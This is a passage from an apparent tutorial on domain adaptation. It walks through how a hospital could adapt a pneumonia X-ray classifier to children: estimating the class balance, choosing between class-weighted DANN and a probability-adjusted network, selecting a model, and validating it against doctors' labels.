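
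In step 2, the hospital labels 200 random X-rays to measure the existing classifier's accuracy and estimate the share of pneumonia, which comes out at about 73% with a standard error of 3 points. A BBSE or EM estimate from unlabelled data would be less trustworthy because P(x|y) has probably changed.

The new class balance rules out plain feature alignment in step 3, because a network that classified the source perfectly and matched the source and target features exactly would misclassify at least half of the children. A version of DANN that weights the source classes to match the target's class shares is a better candidate, as is the unadapted network with its probabilities adjusted to those shares.

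The choice in step 4 matters a great deal. The best candidate that Xiong and colleagues trained for this task had a balanced accuracy of 89.7%. The candidate chosen by source validation had 75.3%, compared with 76.4% for DEV-N and 82.1% for agreement. Agreement is a reasonable way to shortlist a candidate, but the hospital would have to train several algorithms to use it.

In step 5, doctors at the hospital label 100 of the X-rays on which the finalist and the adjusted original disagree. If the finalist is right on 65 of them, the hospital adopts it. If it is right on 52, the hospital keeps the original network and puts its remaining effort into labelling children's X-rays for training.
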